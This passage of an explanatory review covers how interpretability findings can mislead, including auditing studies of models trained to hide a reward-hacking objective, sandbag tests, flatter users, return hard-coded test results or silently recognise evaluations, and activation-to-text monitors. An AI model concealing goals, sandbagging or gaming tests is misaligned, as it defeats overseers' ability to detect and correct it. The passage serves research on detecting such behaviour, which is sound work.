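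The perfect matches held up on new sentences but failed when those sentences used names that were not in the map's training data. Testing on new sentences therefore revealed the problem only when the names were new too.

### Four failure modes

Méloux and colleagues separate four problems that can produce a misleading explanation.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance or on arbitrary choices such as the random seed | The uncorrected correlations in the random BERT |
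| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | One short label for a neuron that responds to several unrelated things |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two units that could each produce the behaviour alone |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | A probe can read sentiment from BERT, so the researcher says that BERT computes it |

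Correcting for multiple comparisons helps only with estimation error, because it only demands stronger evidence that a pattern isn't chance. It doesn't make a bad label fit better, help to choose between two labels that fit equally well, or catch a false claim about a real pattern. With more reviews, the sentiment probe on the random BERT would pass ever stricter corrections, but the claim that this network had learned about sentiment would still be false. Even within estimation error, a correction accounts only for the number of tests, so it can't show whether a feature would reappear in an SAE trained from a different starting point.

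Méloux and colleagues consider non-identifiability the deepest of these problems and illustrate it with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1. Units A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. When a researcher switches off B, the output stays correct, which suggests that A produces it. Switching off A gives equally good evidence for B. The explanations "A alone", "B alone" and "both" all predict the output perfectly for every input. Choosing the simplest explanation eliminates "both", which is the correct answer, and doesn't decide between the other two.

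If the researcher instead sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which "B alone" fails to predict. Setting B to 1 rules out "A alone" in the same way. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

People who label features face the same difficulty, because many labels can fit the same snippets. Méloux and colleagues point out that when the evidence doesn't single out one explanation, researchers are more likely to settle on a false one if they have more possible explanations to choose from. The number of possible free-text labels is practically unlimited.

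### What a match with a random network shows

A feature that also appears in a random network can still matter in a trained one. A trained model might use its "Stark" feature to predict text about Marvel films, while a random model does nothing useful with it. The dashboards for the two features could still show the same examples, so a researcher would need another test, such as an intervention, to tell them apart.

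The comparison can also make labels seem more reliable than they are, because a trained network may clearly beat a random one on average, as it does on place names, even when many of the individual labels are wrong. Méloux and colleagues propose a formal test against many random networks, which deals with inherited patterns but can't show which of several equally well-fitting explanations is right.

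None of these studies shows that browsing causes false discoveries. Heap and colleagues picked features at random and had an AI model label and score them by a fixed procedure, and Sutter and colleagues optimised a map. Nobody browsed from one feature to the next, so the problems come from the displays, scores and methods, and would also affect a researcher who follows a plan. Méloux and colleagues explicitly exempt exploratory work from their recommendations because its purpose is to generate hypotheses, not test them.

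These results suggest that a researcher browsing a model could make a false discovery sooner than the earlier calculation implied. That calculation assumed that a meaningless feature has a 5% chance of looking meaningful, which makes a false discovery likely only after many looks. In a random network, a feature that responds to one word would look meaningful to almost anyone, so a researcher who attributes it to learning could make a false discovery on the first page. The proposed experiment with fixed and interactive dashboards could measure how often this happens if it included pages from random networks without telling participants which ones they were.

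## Labels and findings that were checked again

Researchers sometimes recheck an explanation of a trained network in a new way. The published cases show that such explanations can be wrong, but not how often they are.

### One neuron with several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) interpreted a neuron in BERT in the ordinary way, by reading the sentences that activated it most strongly. These sentences seemed to share a single, simple concept. When the team took the sentences from a different text collection, the same neuron seemed to represent something else. Linear combinations of activations had the same problem.

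One cause is that common text collections cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 5 for song lyrics, 4 for historical dates and 3 for medical questions. In a collection that contains all three, the top examples will all be lyrics. In an encyclopaedia without lyrics they will all be dates, and on a health forum, medical questions. Someone who reads only one of these collections will see a clean pattern and choose much too narrow a label. Testing the label on fresh text from the same collection won't reveal the mistake, because the new top examples will show the same pattern.

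Another cause is the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar activations, so the sentences farthest along a direction often resemble one another even if the direction as a whole has no simple meaning. People reading the sentences can also see a pattern that isn't there.

Some directions did keep their meaning across text collections, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an idea on several collections. A narrow label such as "this neuron's strongest examples in this encyclopaedia are dates" can be true, but it is a mistake to conclude from it that the neuron represents dates.

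### Labels tested on sentences that should fit

In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and scored the labels with the same kind of prediction test that Choi and colleagues used. About 1,700 labels scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, picked 300 of these at random and tested them more directly.

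For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether the activating words fitted the label. They reviewed the test sentences by hand and removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the words and phrases that fitted its label, and 50% of the text that activated it fitted the label. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron. Someone who treats the neuron as a detector of the concept, as in the earlier example with passages about steering, would swap the two names.

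A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. It also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day. Another neuron, labelled as responding to reflexive pronouns, was active on "themselves" but not on "herself", and also in a sentence about a doorknob.

These labels had scored well because the original scores came from only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the score will reflect this only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

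The labels still contained real information. The F1 score, which combines the two percentages, averaged 0.56 when the team paired each label with its own neuron and 0.00 when it paired the labels with random neurons. The test was also strict because it counted any activation above zero as a response, so some of these labels may describe strong activations well and fail only on weak ones.

### Whether the labelled neurons affect the output

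Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model used the labelled neurons. They grouped labels about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, covering about 80,000 neurons in total, and chose tasks that depended on these concepts. One task was for GPT-2 XL to complete "The capital of Canada is". The team replaced the neurons' activations with those from a run with a different country and checked whether the answer changed to match.

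They chose which neurons to swap in three ways: by the score of the relevant label, by how closely the neuron's activation tracked the relevant words in the test sentences, and at random. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect.

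So the concepts did affect the output through these layers, but the labels were a poor guide to which neurons mattered. The team found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, which counts against a claim that one labelled neuron controls a behaviour. A label could still be right about its neuron's role, because the neuron may make a small contribution that others can replace.

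The study covers one older model and one automatic labelling method, so the 64% and 50% aren't error rates for people who browse.

### Features that miss similar text

SAE features are meant to have simpler meanings than neurons, but they can also fail to respond to text that seems to fit. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured a feature's sensitivity, which they define as the probability that it is active on text similar to the examples that activate it. The examples on a dashboard can't reveal this, because they leave out similar text on which the feature was inactive.

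The team sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they collected 15 short examples, the ten that activated it most strongly and five from across its range of activations. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts with the same properties as the examples. The sensitivity score was the share of these new texts that activated the feature.

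Of the features the team could test, 1,347 had a label score of at least 0.9. The typical feature did well on new texts, but 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of them, and 23 on no more than a fifth. A researcher reading the examples for one of these 82 features could reasonably choose a high-scoring label and wrongly assume that the feature detects the concept wherever it appears.

The new texts were based on the example passages rather than the labels, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether a feature responds to everything its label describes. Tian and colleagues chose this approach because a text written from a bad label could fail to activate a good feature. When they added automatic labels to the instructions, the new texts activated the features less often. They think this was because some labels were too general and imprecise. A test based on the labels alone might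 therefore have found more misses.

Most of the misses don't seem to have happened because GPT-4.1-mini wrote texts that were too unlike the examples. People compared 62 of the texts that failed to activate the feature with the original examples, without knowing which texts had failed. They rated 79% of these texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of 24 passages that had activated the feature.

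People and features may still respond to different properties. If every example mentions a watermelon, a reader will think of watermelons, while the feature may depend on a detail of the wording that the reader doesn't notice. The feature would then miss some of the new texts because the reader's label was wrong. Or the label may be right, but the feature may respond to only some texts about watermelons. Tian and colleagues describe a known cause of this second problem, feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" doesn't activate when a more specific one such as "algebra" does.

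The 6% applies only to the features that remained after filtering. The team left out rare features, which had fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and features that depend on a long context, which often stopped activating when their examples were shortened. These rules removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs. Larger SAEs also had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000.

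### An intervention that may have created its own evidence

Many researchers treat an intervention as stronger evidence than a set of examples. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied a case where an intervention seemed to confirm a feature but may have switched on a pathway the model didn't normally use.

The experiment gave GPT-2 Small the same kind of task as the earlier one with Juana and Kristi. If Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Wang and colleagues had already found that some attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens, send a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads use this signal to pick the other name. A layer of neurons between these two groups of heads had seemed to contribute little.

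The team used an optimiser to find a direction in that layer that carried the signal. They then patched the direction by replacing the activation along it with the value from a sentence where the names came in the other order. This cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. The test sentences used names, objects and templates that the optimiser hadn't seen, so the result looked like good evidence that the layer represented the order of the names.

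Makelov and colleagues then split the direction into two parts. One part can't affect the output because the layer's outgoing weights cancel it exactly. If the direction carries the signal, removing this part shouldn't change the effect, but the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the correct name.

They explain this with a tiny network that copies its input. The network has three hidden units and outputs unit 3 plus twice unit 2.

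| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input is 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input is 1, after the patch | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Unit 3 carries the number to the output. Unit 1 also changes with the input but does not affect the output. Unit 2 can affect the output but is dormant, meaning it is always zero. Suppose a researcher patches the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. Between the two inputs, the sum of these units rises by 4, so the patch raises each by 2. Unit 2 is now active for the first time, and the output becomes 5, the same as if the input had changed. The researcher might conclude that units 1 and 2 carry the number, although the network had been using unit 3.

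The team also found a direction in the residual stream that passed the same kind of test. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

| What the team patched | Effect in the layer of neurons | Effect in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the optimiser | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
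| All activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

An effect above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. In the residual stream, the team counted part of the direction as disconnected if the three main heads that use the signal don't read it. The direction kept most of its effect without that part, and it closely matched the direction those heads were most sensitive to.

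The team even found a misleading direction after replacing the neuron layer's weights with random ones, and it had a stronger effect than the one they found with the original weights. They expect such directions in any layer of neurons between two parts of a model that exchange a signal. They saw the same pattern when they made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by patching a single direction.

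### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways the next layer ignores, so a genuine representation may well include a disconnected part. On their view, the misleading directions reflect how the network is arranged.

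They applied the test to unit 3 in the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the number. Part of unit 3's direction is also disconnected from the output, because lowering unit 2 by 1 and raising unit 3 by 2 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed the disconnected part and patched the rest, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly rejected unit 3.

This argument depends on how they scaled the remaining part. They left it shorter than the original direction, whereas Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5, so unit 3 passes. But the misleading combination of units 1 and 2 then passes too, because in a network with a single output, whatever remains of either direction points the same way. The tiny network shows how a patch can activate a dormant unit, but it isn't suitable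 for trying the test meant to detect this.

Wu and colleagues also object that the patch in the layer of neurons changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that consistently moves the model halfway towards another answer is important. Both arguments are reasonable, but the weak effect makes this a less striking example than a patch that reliably misleads a researcher.

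The criticism of the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger. The optimiser learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, and the team tested each direction on that same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may do nothing except produce the one answer it was trained to produce.

The two teams largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search with names, patching the residual stream changed the answer in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% for the layer of neurons. The teams disagree about what to call the weaker direction. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation. The layer might contain two signals that normally cancel out, and the patch might disturb only one of them, but they doubt this happens in every such layer. Either way, a successful patch along a direction is not enough to show that the model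 normally relies on it.

### Curve detectors

Looking at neurons has also led to findings that passed many later tests. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to respond to curves at particular angles. They had noticed similar neurons in every vision model they had explored in detail. They chose curves partly to persuade sceptics, since curves are easy to draw and the neurons are close enough to the input for researchers to trace their connections.

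Many of the images that most strongly activated one of these neurons, 3b:379, were of clocks. Someone who saw only those images could easily have called it a clock detector. The team ran several tests that could distinguish between the two labels or reveal other mistakes.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Generate images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible | The images contained curves, even when the method rewarded variety |
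| Label more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations | Images with matching curves mostly had high activations |
| Trace which parts of an image caused the activation | Curves caused it, including the outlines of clocks |
| Rotate images | As one neuron's response faded, that of a neighbour with a different preferred angle grew |
| Draw artificial curves | Some drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above average |
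| Draw angles and gradually round them off | The response grew as the angles became more like curves |

A follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), used the network's weights to work out how it detects curves, and rebuilt that method as an artificial network. This evidence is different because it doesn't depend on which images the researchers looked at.

The tests also showed some limits. Tiny changes to a drawn curve could change the neuron's activation dramatically. In many images that activated the neuron weakly, the person labelling them had noticed no curve. The team traced what caused these activations and found subtle curves in many of the images. They may well be right, but reinterpreting the images that didn't fit also made the result look better for their claim. When images were weighted by how strongly they activated the neuron, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its average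 activation.

One person did the hand labelling, and only for one neuron. The original set of curve detectors also had gaps at some angles. The main finding held up when Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network, but this turned up additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the original set.

### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a small language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features and published pages that let readers browse them all. One feature seemed to respond to Arabic script, and they tested it in several ways:

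- It was active mainly on Arabic script, so it was specific.
- It responded to much of the Arabic script in the data, so it was also sensitive.
- Raising its activation made the model more likely to produce Arabic script.
- No single neuron behaved in the same way.
- An SAE trained on a second model, with a different random starting point, found a similar feature.

These tests cover several of the faults found in other cases. The sensitivity test checked for Arabic text that the feature missed, and the intervention checked that the feature's effect on the output matched its label. Finding a matching feature in a second model made it less likely that the feature was an accident of one training run. The match doesn't show that training was necessary, though, because Arabic characters are distinctive and a random network might also have a feature for them.

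Bricken and colleagues cite the work on curve detectors as a model for checking a feature. For both findings, researchers can collect test cases without relying on their impression of the feature, because a program can draw a curve or identify Arabic characters. That would be much harder for a feature that seemed to represent deception.

The team presents its detailed studies as proof that some features of this kind exist. The studies don't show that a feature someone finds by browsing is likely to pass the same tests.

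### Papers that disagree

Even careful research can leave it unclear whether a finding is false. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed papers, by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. Both teams studied small networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of reordering the same objects.

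One paper explained the calculation using matrices that represent the reorderings, and the other used subsets of the reorderings. According to Lan and colleagues, a third paper found that both were partly correct, but that readers couldn't compare them directly because the methods differed. Someone counting false discoveries would have to decide whether this example contains two, one or none.

### Why these cases don't give a rate

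Nobody has counted how many published findings about models' internals were never rechecked. Suppose researchers have published 1,000 findings, and other teams have rechecked 30 and found 20 to be false. Two-thirds of the rechecked findings would be false, but the share of all 1,000 that are false could be anywhere from 2% to 99%, depending on the other 970.

The rechecked findings aren't a random sample either. Researchers have more reason to return to a claim that is famous or looks suspicious, and a surprising failure makes a better paper than a routine confirmation. This would make findings in general seem less reliable than they are. But the curve detectors and the Arabic-script feature were chosen as examples that could be tested unusually well, which could make careful findings seem more reliable than they are.

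Many smaller checks never reach a paper. Lan and colleagues note that replications, negative results and corrections are often scattered across forum posts, social media threads and private messages. They propose a shared platform where researchers could record these results next to the original claims and keep revising them. This would help count how many findings fail when checked again, as long as people also reported the checks that found nothing wrong.

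Huang and colleagues and Tian and colleagues give rates, but for neurons and features that had AI-written labels and were sampled by score or by rule, not chosen as worth reporting by someone browsing. Comparing browsing with planned analysis would also require a record of how each researcher arrived at a claim, including the implicit comparisons, which papers often leave out.

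## Investigations where the right answer is known

Nobody has a complete list of what is true of an ordinary trained model, so researchers can't count how many claims about it are false. They can instead train a model to have a hidden behaviour, give the model to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is, and compare the investigators' claims with that behaviour. The experiments with invented shopping data worked in much the same way.

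Planting a behaviour in a model lets researchers measure how often investigators find something that is there. To measure false discoveries, researchers also need cases where the claimed behaviour is absent. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that a convincing result is weak evidence if equally convincing results are common when the target is absent. Suppose one in ten suspected behaviours is real, and a real one looks convincing 90% of the time. Half of the convincing claims are true if an absent behaviour looks convincing 10% of the time, but only 14% are true if it looks convincing 60% of the time. Investigators find real behaviours equally often in both cases, so their success rate on planted behaviours doesn't by itself show how far to trust their claims.

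### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to reward. They trained the model on documents that described this objective, then trained it to conceal the objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

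Three successes among four teams show that people can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to estimate how often (the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%). The success rate also doesn't measure how many of the teams' claims were false, because a team that reported the right objective along with several wrong ones would still have succeeded. And a team that knows somebody has hidden something has little reason to conclude that the model is normal.

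The outcome may also depend on the kind of model. In a similar game by Taylor and colleagues in 2025, investigators who could see only the models' outputs could not identify the models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Such games are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't play again.

### Auditing agents on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic.

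The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them to conceal it, using a weaker and a stronger form of training. Combining the two planting methods with the two forms of concealment training gave four models for each behaviour.

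The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. After each run it had to name ten candidate behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | What the agent received | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper | Continuations of raw text, from many prompts written by another AI model | 58.0% |
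| User sampling with a helper | Messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | Answers whose first words the tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| None | Chat only | 35.5% |
| Petri | Summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Answers given while the tool pushed the activations in an "honest" direction | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the model's outputs. Five others used its internals: honesty steering, a second kind of steering, SAE features, activation oracles and the logit lens. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about activations. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into predictions of the next word.

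These five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations and had the same concealment training (34.4% instead of 33.5%). With the stronger concealment training, they lowered success by 3.5 points for models that had learned from documents and by 3.8 points for those that had learned from conversations. The gains and losses roughly cancel out, but honesty steering lowers the average. The other four tools together averaged roughly 39%, a little better than chat alone.

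The scores don't give a false discovery rate. With chat alone, all ten guesses were wrong in 64.5% of runs, and at least one was right in the rest, so between 65% and 96% of all guesses did not match the planted behaviour. That share is high partly because the agent had to make ten guesses about a model with one planted behaviour. Some of the guesses that didn't match may still have been true, because the team did not remove the quirks that Llama already had.

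The 56 models could still provide the missing comparison. For example, researchers could count how often the agent reports flattery in the 52 models where nobody planted it. They would have to allow for any flattery in the original Llama, but the count would come much closer to measuring false alarms than the success rate does.

### Tools that led the agent astray

Of the tools that act on a model's internals, honesty steering most clearly misled the agent. Steered models often produced false confessions of misconduct. The agent noticed that the steered and unsteered answers differed and investigated the difference, which left less time for productive questions. The tool lowered the success rate by 11 points on the easiest models.

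The agent correctly observed that steering changed the model's answer, but it mistakenly treated the resulting confession as evidence of how the model normally behaves. This error is different from choosing a bad label, and people who steer a feature on Neuronpedia could make it too.

The results with Petri suggest that AI agents, at least, can fixate on an idea they are given. Petri ran 106 scenarios on each model and kept the 50 conversations that scored as most concerning or bizarre. Agents that read summaries of these conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised.

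The summaries did help with some behaviours. Agents with Petri identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. But they identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone. Petri's scenarios mostly gave models an opportunity for serious sabotage, so the summaries steered the agents towards what the scenarios covered. A list of suggested labels on a dashboard could affect people similarly, though this experiment tested only AI agents.

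SAE features provided both good and bad leads. One behaviour was scepticism about specific laws that would regulate AI. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with SAE features. Features about regulation and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask the model about AI policy, and it confirmed the idea from the answers. Other tools did even better, finding the behaviour in up to 15 of 16 runs.

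Another model wrote code that just returned the expected test results. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a good clue. In response, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and it missed the behaviour. This wasn't a false discovery, but it shows that an accurate feature label doesn't necessarily lead to an accurate conclusion.

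The SAE tool also filtered what the agent saw. It ran 50 standard prompts through the model, found the 50 most active features at each token, and discarded tokens where an AI judge found no common theme among the features. Sheshadri and colleagues added this filter because the raw lists were too long and noisy, but it also hid incoherent lists that might have made the agent more cautious about the rest.

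Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, had more success with individual neurons. They compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. The comparison removes much of what the two models share, including quirks that predate the retraining. The method requires a copy of the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

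Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find by examining a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow retraining changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A behaviour that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out across the activations, so success on planted behaviours may overstate how well a tool finds other behaviours.

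### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary sentences, so nobody has to work out a label from examples. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models for a close reconstruction.

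This reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The team first trained both models on summaries of text, which gave them a readable style, and added a penalty to preserve it. The finished models reconstructed 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The right answer is known for the parts of each description that concern the text the model was reading, because anyone can check that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an AI judge to do this and found false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training even as the reconstructions improved. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention.

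The mistakes followed some patterns:

- Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details.
- Claims that recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this was too noisy to verify individual claims.

These patterns give readers a sensible way to use the tool, but they come from claims about the text. A claim such as "the model suspects a test" is about the model's internal state, and readers can't confirm it from the passage. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because activations at nearby tokens depend on mostly the same text. Kamitani and Shirakawa make the general point that results which share a source of error add less evidence than the same number of independent results.

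In one investigation, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's internals referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched languages. This led the team to suspect that the training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They looked for such data and found it, which gave them evidence independent of the descriptions.

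In another test, the team looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised an evaluation without mentioning it. For each conversation, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens and flagged the conversation if an AI grader found such a sign in any of them. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, this rule would wrongly flag 39% of ordinary conversations (1 − 0.99^50).

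The team checked the grader against 186 descriptions that two people had graded by hand, and it agreed on 97% of them. That alone would not rule out a serious problem, because with 50 looks per conversation, a 3% false-alarm rate per look would flag 78% of ordinary conversations. The team therefore ran the whole procedure on 50 internal coding conversations, where the sign should be rare. Only 2 were flagged, both about designing evaluations, so taking 50 looks per conversation did not produce many false alarms in this sample.

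Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents that investigated the model Marks and colleagues built. These agents found the root cause of the model's misconduct more often than agents with other tools did, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, says that Anthropic's interpretability team is shifting towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. It reports that translating activations into text is proving feasible and is the basis of monitors that Anthropic now runs in production. But the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This limited role fits the evidence on false claims, because a monitor can be useful even when many of its individual statements are wrong, if people check its alarms.

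### How often AI agents report false patterns

In the Google DeepMind paper *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of false claims directly. They studied patterns in models' outputs, not their activations, but the work is still relevant to browsing because the AI agents chose what to examine, formed their own hypotheses and decided which ones to report.

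The agents looked for patterns in five tasks. The two text tasks were about when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English and when it answers without hedging. The three image tasks were about when a model favours certain colours of cat, when it mostly draws right-handed people, and when it correctly reflects a pattern across a vertical line.

Nobody knew the true patterns in advance, so the team estimated how many reported patterns were false by testing each one on 100 new queries. If a pattern is absent, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of the false patterns should have p-values above 0.5. If 3 of 10 reported patterns did, the team would estimate that 6 were false. The team counted patterns with a p-value of at most 0.05 as true discoveries.

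The agents used five methods, none of which included a statistical test.

| Method | FDR, text | FDR, images | True discoveries per run, text | True discoveries per run, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model about its own behaviour | 93% | 67% | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Fixed set of topics, one sample each | 70% | 67% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Fixed set of topics, repeated samples | 63% | 59% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive search for unusual cases | 45% | 51% | 3.1 | 3.7 |
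| Adaptive investigator with a research log | 27% | 53% | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Madras and colleagues summarise these rates as roughly 40% to 95%, and consider them too high for work where reliability matters. The students who explored synthetic data averaged 73.8%, which is within that range, although their task was very different.

Adaptive methods, which choose each query in light of the last as browsing does, did not produce more false discoveries than fixed methods in this comparison, and may have produced fewer. On the text tasks, both adaptive methods had clearly lower FDRs than both fixed ones. Their FDRs were also lower on the image tasks, but the uncertainty was too large to be confident in the difference. One plausible reason for the lower rates is that an adaptive agent can return to a suspected pattern and gather more evidence, while a fixed set of topics leaves few queries for each topic.

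The methods differed in more than planning, so this comparison can't isolate its effect. The results also depended heavily on the AI model behind the agent. For patterns in recipe length, the adaptive search for unusual cases had a false discovery rate of 83% with a Gemini model, 75% with a GPT model and 8% with a Claude model.

The agents may also have reported weak patterns to fill a list. Most methods averaged exactly 7.5 reported patterns per run on most tasks, which suggests that the agents had a set number to reach. If so, letting them stop early might have lowered the error rates.

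### Testing the patterns with e-values

The team then split each agent's queries in half. The agent used the first half to search for patterns and the second half to test the ones it wanted to report. Because the test used new outputs, it had to correct only for the number of patterns tested, not for every pattern the agent had examined during the search.

The correction uses e-values, which measure evidence against the hypothesis that a pattern is absent. An e-value can't be negative, and it averages at most 1 if the pattern is absent. It is like the money someone has after starting with $1 and betting that the pattern is present, at odds that would be fair if it were absent. If the pattern is absent, the bettor can't expect to make money, so ending up with $50 is strong evidence that the pattern is real.

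One of several ways to turn a p-value into an e-value is to divide 0.5 by the square root of the p-value. A p-value of 0.01 then gives an e-value of 5, 0.04 gives 2.5, and 0.25 gives 1. An investigator can combine evidence from successive batches of new queries by multiplying their e-values, so two batches with e-values of 5 and 2.5 give 12.5.

The eBH procedure is a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values. It ranks K patterns from the largest e-value to the smallest and sets the limit at rank k to K/(αk), where α is the target FDR. As in Benjamini-Hochberg, it finds the lowest-ranked pattern whose e-value is at least the limit for its rank, then accepts that pattern and every pattern ranked above it. With five patterns and a target of 10%, the limit is 50 divided by the rank.

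| Pattern | p-value | e-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00016 | 40 | 50 | accept |
| B | 0.00028 | 30 | 25 | accept |
| C | 0.00063 | 20 | 16.7 | accept |
| D | 0.016 | 4 | 12.5 | reject |
| E | 0.69 | 0.6 | 10 | reject |

The ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10% would also accept D. The advantage of the stricter eBH is that its guarantee holds even for related tests, such as tests of claims about long soup recipes and long stew recipes.

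Suppose eBH tests K patterns and accepts R of them. Each false pattern it accepts adds 1/R to the share of accepted patterns that are false. Every accepted pattern has an e-value E of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/K. For a false pattern, E averages at most 1, so each false pattern adds at most α/K to the share on average. At most K patterns are false, so the average share is at most α, even if the tests aren't independent.

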